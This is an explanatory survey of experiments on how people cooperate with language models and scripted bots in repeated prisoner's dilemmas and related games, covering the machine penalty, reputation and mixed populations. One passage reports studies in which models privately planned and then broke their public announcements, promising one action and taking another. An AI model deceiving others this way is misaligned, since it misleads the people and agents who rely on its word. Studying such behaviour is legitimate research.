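Experimenters have long used opponents whose rule the subjects did not know. Duffy and colleagues mention a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, whose subjects knew that they faced a programmed opponent but not its strategy. (The "program" was an experimenter playing tit-for-tat.)

In a similar experiment, reported in *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or against each other. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Participants who faced the model knew it was an AI chatbot, and it kept no memory from one game to the next. Some pairs could also chat.

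| Partner | Chat | People's cooperation, all rounds | People's cooperation, round one | Rounds that came after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 89% | 16% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% | 83% | 29% |

The human players were responsible for the low figure without chat. The model opened with cooperation in at least 98% of those games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. The model then usually retaliated for several rounds. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of the people in this condition always defected.

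Over an expected five rounds, someone who always cooperated could earn about 150 points. Someone who always defected would get 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total, if the model kept retaliating. Even a completely selfish person should have cooperated, so the people who defected were not exploiting a weak opponent. They may have expected the model to defect, or misjudged the value of later rounds, as many of Duffy's subjects did.

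One conversation before the game removed most of the problem, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one was enough because the model was predictable, following the rule it stated and rarely defecting first.

People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner, even when both could chat before every round. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a human, with an estimated share of 40%, but its share against GPT-5.2 was zero. The most common strategy against the model was unconditional cooperation, with a share of 40%, compared with 15% against a human.

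These shares are uncertain, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation can be told apart only in rounds after a defection, and only 16% of rounds with the model were of this kind. The difference in unconditional cooperation could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.062). Anwar and Georgalos give a similar warning about their estimates.

The comparison between partners has other limits. The human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while the people who chatted with the model played in Lancaster and had two or three minutes. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the change of laboratory to matter. They had no human pairs without chat, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people who cannot talk cooperate less with a machine than with a person. Players never knew that a round was the last, so the experiment does not test backward induction.

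In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each of 30 participants played three matches with a fixed length of 50 rounds, one supposedly against a person, one against a rule-based program and one against a language model. In fact GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, chose the moves in all three. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed person and about 48% of the time with each supposed machine. They also took 14% to 21% longer to decide when they thought they were playing a person.

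The opponent was the same whatever the label, so the label probably caused the difference. But the effect came mainly from the 15 men, and the women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based program than with the supposed language model, so a larger sample might give a different result. Jiang and colleagues measured cooperation over all 50 rounds together, so their results don't show whether people defect earlier when they expect a machine to reason back from the end. An experimenter could test this by telling players in advance which round is the last, varying only the label, and comparing when people first defect.

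### Not knowing what the opponent is

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions*, bots that passed as human were better than real people at getting their partners to cooperate. When people were correctly told that they were playing a bot, cooperation fell and the bots' advantage disappeared.

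This seems to conflict with the theory, in which telling Column that Row is a tit-for-tat bot makes Column cooperate until the last round. But Column then knows the bot's rule, whereas Ishowo-Oloko's participants learned only that they were playing a bot, which could follow any rule. An operator who has to disclose that a player is a machine might therefore lose less cooperation by also disclosing how it plays. The effect of chat in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment fits this idea, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of disclosure directly.

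Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied 3,552 people online in several two-player games. People who knew they were playing with a language model were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* similarly concludes from earlier work that machines can get people to cooperate in repeated games when people are unsure whether they are playing with one, but that people cooperate less once they know.

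### Different beliefs or less guilt?

Researchers call the drop in cooperation with machines the "machine penalty", and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. The finding predates language models. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people became more selfish when they played with computers and tried to exploit them.

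People may cooperate less because they expect something different from a machine, or because they feel less guilty about exploiting it. A one-round prisoner's dilemma shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates, and let *g* be the guilt, in units of payoff, from defecting against a partner who does. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, a player cooperates if

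$$p-(1-p)\geq p\,(1.5-g),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p\geq\frac{1}{g+0.5}.$$

Someone with *g* = 1 cooperates if *p* is at least 67%. Suppose they expect 70% of people to cooperate. They would defect against a machine if they thought it only 60% likely to cooperate, or if they still expected 70% but their guilt, *g*, fell to 0.8, which would raise the threshold to 77%. An experiment that changes only the label, like the one by Jiang and colleagues, can't distinguish these two cases.

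According to Anwar and Georgalos, Karpus and colleagues (2021) asked people in one-round games what they expected of their opponent and recorded how they played. Participants expected a machine to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it, so different expectations can't explain the lower cooperation.

Another solution is to let the machine move first. Once a player has seen it cooperate, *p* is 1, and in the example only a player whose guilt is below 0.5 will defect. Similarly, the second mover in a standard trust game decides how much to return after the first has taken the risk, so doubts about whether the first mover will cooperate no longer matter. Dvorak found that people were still less trustworthy towards a language model. Guilt in the narrow sense may not be the cause, though. People may return money to reward a kind intention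 and not see one in a machine, or they may not care about a machine's earnings if nobody gets to spend them.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* gives another reason to doubt that low expectations fully explain the machine penalty. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before every choice. They knew whether they were playing people or machines. They cooperated about as much with language models that acted fairly as with other people, but less with models that almost always cooperated. If the penalty came only from a fear that machines will defect, it should have been smallest for the models that cooperated most.

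People's beliefs about their opponent still matter, but being told that it is a machine can change those beliefs in either direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The equilibrium guess is zero. Students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it, while four expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize.

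In a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, a player who expects a machine to use backward induction has a reason to defect from the start, because the machine should do the same, while one who expects it to be cooperative has a reason to keep cooperating. Neither belief was accurate in the contest, where both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, guessed 50. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 would have won. The students always played each other first, so part of the change may come from having had longer to think.

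Beliefs about the opponent matter more in repeated games, because even someone who feels no guilt should cooperate with a machine that retaliates. The participants who always defected in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment therefore seem more likely to have misjudged the model than to have felt no guilt about exploiting it. But Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected, and they name measuring those expectations as the next step.

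Their evidence on promises does not settle the matter either, because it comes mostly from GPT-5.2. They report that speakers who promised to cooperate if their partner did kept their word in 94% to 98% of cases, and suggest that people feel bound by promises even to a machine. But the count includes the model's own promises. When the two sides chatted before every round, people made only about 10 of the roughly 520 promises of this kind.

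Talking to a machine seems to increase cooperation, and it did so before language models existed. In a 2018 experiment by Crandall and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos also describe, giving a learning program ready-made messages roughly doubled its mutual cooperation with people, to the level of human pairs. Messages could change what people expect, how they feel about the machine, or both.

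The penalty also depends on the setting. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when people saw only anonymous results for their whole group, their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether a partner was labelled as an AI. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people exploit cooperative machines in some countries but not in others, so this exploitation is unlikely to be a fixed human response to machines.

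## Whether language models build and respond to reputations

To profit from a reputation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has to cooperate early so that others trust it, stop cooperating when the future no longer matters, and work out what kind of opponent it faces. A program can do one of these without the others. Tit-for-tat earns trust from the start but still cooperates in the last round, while a script that always defects makes the best selfish choice in the last round but never earns trust. When a language model cooperates, and with whom, is therefore better evidence of how it handles reputations than its average rate of cooperation.

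### Ten rounds with a known end

In April 2026, Affonso published tests of 25 models and 38 games. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Affonso told the models in the prompt that they would play ten rounds with the same player. The prompt also included the payoffs and all earlier moves, and used neutral letters such as J and F for the two options. Nine larger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripts, once for each combination of game and script. The other 16 models, most of them smaller, also played each other.

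The table shows how often five of the models cooperated. It combines results from several games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
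| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the tenth and last round of 41 out of 72 games (57%), one more than in round nine. It played much like tit-for-tat, nearly always copying the opponent's previous move, and showed no sign of treating the last round differently. If it also copied in round ten, its cooperation rate there reflects the scripts' moves rather than near-random choice, and the scripts had cooperated in about 59% of the ninth rounds.

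Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine and in none of the 61 games in round ten. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did almost the same. Affonso leaves GPT-4.1 out of this group only because it did not cooperate in more than 50% of its games in round nine, as the group's definition requires.

GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly. Backward induction leads to this strategy against an opponent known to be rational, but it scores poorly against many scripted bots. These tests used the standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 14 points, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 32.

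### Changes between versions

Cooperation fell sharply from OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, with GPT-4.1 Mini in between at 38.5%. It rose across Google's small models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for 3 Flash. The larger models show no steady trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and its successor, 3.1 Pro, 36%.

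Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated about 70% of the time, and its two small Haiku models about 40%. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in their opponents. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated on the previous move 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. Going by how Haiku 4.5 responded to each kind of move, it would have cooperated about half the time against opponents as cooperative as Opus's.

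All three companies have released newer models since these tests, and these may play differently again.

### A reputation equilibrium or something simpler?

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's pattern as the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a player earns trust and then exploits it. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning seems to support this, as they often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" until round nine, then switched to "strategic" and "defect".

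However, the timing does not quite fit. In the ten-round example where Column thinks there is a 60% chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, an ordinary Row defects in round nine, while Column cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Column is betting that Row will return its cooperation, not building a reputation. With the standard payoffs in these tests, the bet is worth making in round nine if there is at least a one-third chance that Row will cooperate in return.

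Gemini 3 Pro therefore played more like someone responding to a possible tit-for-tat player than like a selfish player imitating one. This was also a good way to play against the scripts it faced, since several were tit-for-tat or close variants. The tests did not state or vary the chance of meeting such a script, so they cannot show whether the model's play depended on that chance.

A simpler explanation would be that the model had learned a rule. Many texts cover the prisoner's dilemma, and a model trained on them could have picked up the advice to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The change in vocabulary fits this explanation just as well, because the same texts also cover trust and reputation.

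Some evidence suggests that smaller models have learned associations of this kind. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance of another round than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. But when the end was fixed, the model neither defected, as backward induction requires, nor showed the partial drop in cooperation seen in people. The paper concludes that the model recalled a strategy associated with the type of game and did not reason back from the last round. It adds that the larger models in Affonso's tests may be capable of more.

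Gemini 3 Pro may also have worked out that defection earns more in round ten, the last round, without reasoning back to earlier rounds. It cooperated exactly as often in round nine as in round eight, so there is no sign that it used backward induction beyond the last round.

People learn to defect earlier with practice, and models might too. *SODE* (2026) describes a test of this. Each of five anonymous agents plays one ten-round match with every other agent. They then repeat the whole set of matches, and the researchers check whether the first defection comes earlier with each repetition.

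A preference for cooperation is a poor explanation of Gemini's play because Gemini never cooperated in the last round. Such a preference could explain Claude Opus 4.6's play, but so could a habit of copying the opponent's last move. Testing the model with progressively larger rewards for defecting in the last round, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

### Stating the chance of meeting tit-for-tat

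An experimenter could test these explanations by telling the model how likely it is to face tit-for-tat. Suppose the payoffs are standard, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The opponent is a tit-for-tat program with probability *p*, and otherwise a program that always defects.

Cooperating in round one costs the model 1 point if the opponent always defects. Against tit-for-tat, opening with defection gains 1 point, but the model then loses 3 in the next round by making peace, so opening with cooperation is worth 2 more. A player who wants as many points as possible therefore opens with cooperation if

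$$2p\geq 1-p,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p\geq\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The explanations then predict different play:

| What the model does | Stated chance of tit-for-tat: 5% | Stated chance of tit-for-tat: 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its expected points | Defects in round 1, then makes peace if the opponent cooperated | Cooperates in round 1, defects in round 10 |
| Follows a learned rule for the last round | Cooperates in round 1, defects in round 10 | The same |
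| Prefers to cooperate with cooperators | Cooperates in round 1, and in round 10 if the opponent has cooperated | The same |

This would test how a model responds to what it knows about its opponent. To test whether the model builds a reputation of its own, the experimenter has to vary what the opponent believes about the model. The opponent could be a program that plays Column's part in the earlier ten-round example, and the experimenter could explain this in the prompt. If the program assigns zero probability to the model being a tit-for-tat player, it defects throughout, and cooperating early gains the model nothing. If the probability is 60%, a selfish model should imitate tit-for-tat for eight rounds and defect in the ninth. A model following a learned rule would wait until the tenth round to defect, and would probably cooperate early in both cases.

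As of October 2026, there appear to be no published tests of language models on the chain-store game, and none on the centipede game that specify how likely each type of opponent is. Affonso included centipede games with six and ten moves but did not report how each model played them.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) comes closer. It gives a model a social value orientation, which describes how much a player cares about the other's payoff, and then measures the probability that the model takes or passes at each of six moves. This changes the model's preferences rather than its beliefs about its opponent, but the same measurements could test beliefs. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, for example, a selfish model should start passing at move three once the stated chance that its opponent is an altruist reaches one in seven.

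### When the model does not know which round is last

A test of backward induction has to tell the model when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects the first version of the study, which failed to do this. The prisoner's dilemma always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. Models cooperated in roughly 89% to 95% of their valid choices and continued to cooperate through round 15.

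The first version compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts when everyone knows which round is last. But the models could not have known that round 15 was the last. As in the game against Grim, cooperation can be in a player's own interest when another round is likely enough. A selfish model could therefore have cooperated throughout, so cooperation at the end would not show that it had failed to use backward induction.

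Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found an error in how their software read the answers. A limit on reply length caused some models to return nothing, and the software replaced the missing answers with fixed actions. In a study of reputation, a model that failed to answer could therefore look like a commitment type. The error made the published results for one model, Kimi K2, unusable.

### Working out what the opponent is

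A player can respond to its opponent's moves without working out the opponent's rule, as tit-for-tat does. In Affonso's tests, the most cooperative models cooperated every time with a script that always cooperated. This result reveals little about whether they had worked out the script's rule. A selfish player who had done so would have exploited the script, but a model that preferred cooperation might have cooperated anyway.

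Rock-paper-scissors avoids this problem, because the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), Zheng, Zhou and Wang compared six language models with people against two bots that follow simple rules:

| Bot | After a win | After a loss | People's wins minus the bot's | Models' wins minus the bot's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay | Repeats its move | Plays the move that beats its last one | +2.01 | +4.50 |
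| Lose-stay | Plays the move that its last one beats | Repeats its move | +6.42 | −6.44 |

The models did better than people against the win-stay bot, but they may not have worked out its rule. A fixed habit of playing the move that beats their own last move could produce both of their results. Suppose a player has just won with paper against rock and now plays scissors. The win-stay bot switches to paper and loses again, while the lose-stay bot repeats rock and wins. A habit may also have helped people, since they often repeat a winning move, which is the right response to the lose-stay bot.

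The results also differed between the six models, all of which are now old. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, finished 7 wins ahead of the win-stay bot and 20 behind the lose-stay bot. Only Claude 3.7 finished ahead of both, and its lead over the lose-stay bot averaged less than one win.

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies. They report that the models did at least as well as the best of these. When an opponent changed strategy partway through a match, the models reportedly adapted within a few rounds.

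The comparison with people is unreliable because it uses only ten participants and the paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, the models adapted as fast as people or faster, but according to the introduction, they were slower. In the detailed results, the models took 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4.

Some of the reported payoffs also seem impossible. Against opponents that did not change strategy, models cooperated 81% of the time and reportedly earned 4.25. A cooperator gets at most 3 points per round and a defector at most 5, so if 4.25 means points per round, the models could have earned at most about 3.4. The study therefore cannot establish whether models or people adapt faster.

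There is better evidence that models stop testing others too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model assigned 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model saw only their records so far. The prompt included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model each completed the 50-question task 30 times.

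In many runs, the models gave nearly all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. Some mistakes were unavoidable, because even after 25 questions each, the better peer would have the worse record about one time in five. But the Qwen model often gave nearly all the questions to the worse peer even when the peers' success rates were 10% and 50%. GPT-5 tested the peers more than the other models, but it still often settled on one too early.

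Choi and colleagues then tried to help a small Qwen model by giving it a formula that scores each peer and adds a bonus for less-tested ones. When one peer succeeded 60% of the time and the other 40%, the formula cut the share of runs in which the model ended up relying on the worse peer from 50% to 23%. The share fell to zero when a calculator worked out the scores, so the model could act on the scores but did not reliably compute them.

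The peers in this experiment had fixed success rates and no strategies, so the experiment tested how well the models judged competence. But the same weakness could matter in a repeated game, because a player who never defects cannot tell whether an opponent is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally.

### Broken promises and trust

Models can also try to influence what others expect by announcing what they will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put models in groups of five to play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. After seeing what everyone had done, it gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and its next prompt included these scores.

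How often a model acted differently from what it had announced depended heavily on the game. In groups where every player was the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 did so between 0% and 62% of the time, GPT-5.2 between 15% and 97%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. Where this was most common, the model had usually written a private plan to take a different action from the one it announced. But the prompt asked for the planned action and the planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The written plan also may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

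Models that broke their announcements sometimes helped the other players by doing so. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order. Everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 and Llama both ordered something other than what they had announced in more than 96% of cases. The GPT-5.2 group ended up with expensive meals and earned 2 each, whereas the Llama models announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned almost 3 each.

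When a single Llama model played the dining game with four Claude models, it earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude models earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, although it could see that they had ordered expensive meals in earlier rounds. The gap in earnings lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama had this record and its own trust scores to guide it.

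GPT-4, an older model, made the opposite mistake. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in games with a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, but less well in games that required coordination. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after a single bad experience, so it treated an opponent who made one mistake the same as one who always defects.

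When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, they changed what they announced over the rounds, but not what they ordered. In the first round, both usually promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, and their average trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to 4. They had gained a reputation for honesty without becoming more cooperative, and each still earned 2 per round.

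## How the make-up of a mixed population changes beliefs and play

A player on an online platform often can't tell whether the next opponent is a person, a language model or a script, but may know roughly how common each is. The player can use these shares as the prior.

Take the last round of a dilemma in which one player moves first. The first mover gets 1 by trusting an opponent who returns the trust, −0.5 by trusting one who doesn't, and 0 by not trusting. If *p* is the chance that the opponent returns trust, trusting pays if

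$$p-0.5\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

| Opponent | Share of the pool | Chance of returning trust | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 15% | 9% |
| Model agents | 30% | 57% | 17% |
| Tit-for-tat scripts | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Whole pool | 100% | | 36% |

Trusting therefore gains only 0.04 on average. The inputs are illustrative. The shares and the 15% are invented, and the 57% is how often Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of Affonso's tests. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round. If the model agents play like Gemini, the total falls to 19% and trusting loses 0.22 on average. A player deciding whether to trust therefore needs to know how the language models play, as well as that they make up 30% of the opponents.

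The result also depends on how often people return trust. If they did so 10% of the time instead of 15%, the total would be 33.1%, just too low. Their rate may depend on how many bots they meet. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, told 4,171 participants whether they were playing with a bot or a person, and then gave them a new human partner. Those who had played with a bot cooperated less with the new partner than those who had played with a person. Tit-for-tat bots encouraged later cooperation, and uncooperative bots reduced it. Their *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (2025) found that people were less generous in a network when they knew it contained bots. A first mover therefore can't assume that people will play the same way when the share of bots changes.

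### Which moves tell opponents apart

Now suppose the first mover trusts the same opponent in every round of a ten-round match, and an opponent who once fails to return trust never returns it again. These chances, also illustrative, multiply to the same last-round figures as before:

| | People | Model agents | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns trust in all of rounds 1 to 8 | 60% | 95% | 100% |
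| If so, returns it in round 9 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| If so, returns it in round 10 | 50% | 67% | 100% |

Bayes' rule then gives the first mover's beliefs about the opponent:

| After seeing | Person | Model agent | Script | Chance of returned trust in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 30% | 10% | 36% |
| Eight rounds of returned trust | 48% | 38% | 13% | 48% |
| Nine rounds of returned trust | 34% | 48% | 19% | 67% |

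The good record over nine rounds mostly rules out people who would have defected by then. It hardly separates model agents from scripts, since the ratio between them falls only from 3:1 to 2.6:1. If the model agents always defect in round ten, the same record raises the chance of returned trust in that round to only 35%.

A single early defection is much more informative. It rules out a script, and if it comes in the first eight rounds, the opponent is a person with probability 94%. The 94% figure assumes that models rarely defect first, which was true of GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos.

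To separate the opponents who cooperate, a player has to see how they respond to something other than cooperation. Huynh and colleagues trained software to recognise four rules from sequences of moves, and then applied it to language models. One of the rules is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. In a dilemma where both players move at once, the rules lead to these moves:

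| In the last round | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Only the opponent cooperated | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Only the player cooperated | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Both defected | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

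While both players cooperate, three of the four rules look the same. One defection by the player separates unconditional cooperation from the other two, but separating tit-for-tat from win-stay, lose-shift takes another round.

None of the four rules depends on the round number, although Huynh and colleagues found that language models tended to defect as the game ended. Huynh and colleagues set aside the cases where their software was unsure, since these might involve rules it had not learned.

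### When many opponents are copies

So far the first mover has known how often each kind of opponent returns trust. Suppose instead that all the model agents are copies of one new model with the same instructions, and the first mover thinks they are equally likely to return trust 57% of the time or never. The overall chance that a copy returns trust is then 28.5%, so trusting one in the last round loses 0.07 on average.

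Trusting a copy once, as a test, may still be worthwhile. If the copy returns trust, the 57% figure must be right, and trusting any later copy is worth 0.36. The chance of this is 28.5%, so the expected gain from a single later meeting is 0.10, which already exceeds the expected loss from the test. With 30 copies in the pool, the test is well worth running.

Testing one person tells the first mover much less about other people than testing one copy of a model tells them about the other copies. If people decide independently and the first mover knows that 15% of them return trust, one person's choice is no evidence about the next person's. If the first mover is unsure of the 15% figure, each person's choice gives a little evidence about the rest. Mistakes about individual people also tend to average out over many matches, while a mistake about the model is repeated with every copy.

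*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on the same underlying model also share its failure modes and security vulnerabilities. A player who finds a sequence of moves that makes one copy give in can try it on all the others, whereas each person may need a different approach. But the operator could fix the weakness in every copy at once, which would make the sequence useless.

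Different models are not independent either. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured whether models got the same questions wrong. For *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across models from four families, the correlation was 0.40, and ten were equivalent to about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among larger models and among models from the same company. Using models from several companies only partly solves the problem, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models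 from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

These studies concern answers to questions, and models that make similar mistakes may still play differently. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's models differed widely from one another in how often they cooperated. There is some evidence that models make similar choices when there is no right answer. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), when simply asked to pick something, even different models agreed with each other much more often than people, who agreed 14% of the time. A player could reasonably treat copies of a model with the same instructions as almost one opponent, but should be more careful about applying lessons from one model to another.

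### Whether cooperative types survive

The share of each type in a population can change over time, and the theory of reputation explains why cooperative types might disappear. In the ten-round example with a 60% doubt, an ordinary Row earned 9.5 by imitating tit-for-tat. A real tit-for-tat player earns only 8 in Row's place, because it still cooperates when Column defects in round ten. If people switch to whichever strategy earns more, the imitators will gradually replace the real tit-for-tat players.

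Researchers also study this with evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because of which strategies were allowed to compete. With that restricted set of strategies, the game had many fully cooperative equilibria and none with constant defection, whereas every equilibrium of the full finite game leads to constant defection. In Nachbar's new simulations, which kept the equilibria of the full game, players eventually exploited cooperation until it died out.

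With *a* = 1.5, for example, players who all cooperate for ten rounds earn 10 each. Someone who defects only in round ten earns 10.5, so this strategy spreads. Once nearly everyone uses it, they earn 9 each, and someone who defects from round nine earns 9.5. Each time one of these strategies takes over, it becomes profitable to defect one round earlier. But Nachbar found that a population could appear to settle down and remain partly cooperative for a long time before this process ended cooperation.

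Cressman (1996), in *Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, later proved that mutual defection is stable and that any initial mixture ends at an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat can still matter before the mixture reaches equilibrium. Sigmund and Nowak (1995), in *Invasion dynamics of the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, describe its role in the evolution of cooperation as "essential, but transient".

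Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (1996) adds rational players to an evolutionary model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Kreps and colleagues had assumed some uncertainty about whether a player was a tit-for-tat type, but this uncertainty arises within Guttman's model. The model predicts more voluntary cooperation in societies where people move around less.

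*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a month-long experiment with 94 people. The 36 players who kept cooperating until their partner defected earned less than the others, but overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout.

Mao and colleagues then simulated selfish players who learn from past opponents. With no steady cooperators in the population, these players eventually defected from round one. When 40% of the population were steady cooperators, most of the selfish players kept cooperating until round eight or nine, even after 4,000 games. The shift between these outcomes came when steady cooperators made up about 10% of the population.

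The calculation used for Andreoni and Miller's experiment gives the same figure. With the payoffs scaled as before, *a* was 2 and *b* was −1. If a share α of the opponents are steady cooperators and the rest always defect, cooperating until round nine and defecting in round ten is better than constant defection if

$$11\alpha-(1-\alpha)>2\alpha,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \alpha>\tfrac{1}{10}.$$

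Above this share, constant defection is no longer the best reply even if every other selfish player always defects.

The simulation holds the share of steady cooperators fixed however little they earn, so it doesn't contradict Nachbar. It shows that they can sustain cooperation among others, but not that they would survive selection. The experiment provides some evidence that they would, since 36 people kept cooperating for a month at a cost to themselves, but it didn't replace them with players who earned more. Participants also met each other about seven times on average, without knowing who was who, so some may have cooperated to keep the whole group cooperative. A few told the researchers that the length of the experiment made cooperation rational.

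Scripts face a different kind of selection, because they last as long as somebody runs them. Normann and Sternberg (2021) studied markets in which one firm let an algorithm set its prices. The firms with algorithms earned significantly less than their rivals, which might persuade a firm to switch its algorithm off even if it earns more with the algorithm than it would without it.

### How many bots it takes

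The 10% threshold depends on repetition. In a one-round dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating, however many unconditional cooperators there are. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) models a dilemma in which defecting earns *r* more than cooperating, whichever move the other player makes. Cooperative bots made up as much as half the population. When everyone could meet everyone else and players closely copied whoever earned most, the other players still ended up defecting. The bots raised cooperation only when earnings had less influence on whom players copied.

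Bots that respond to other players may promote cooperation more than bots that don't. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* reports a 2026 model by Hintze and Adami in which agents that mimicked other players made cooperation easier to establish in a public goods game, where group members decide whether to contribute to a shared pot.

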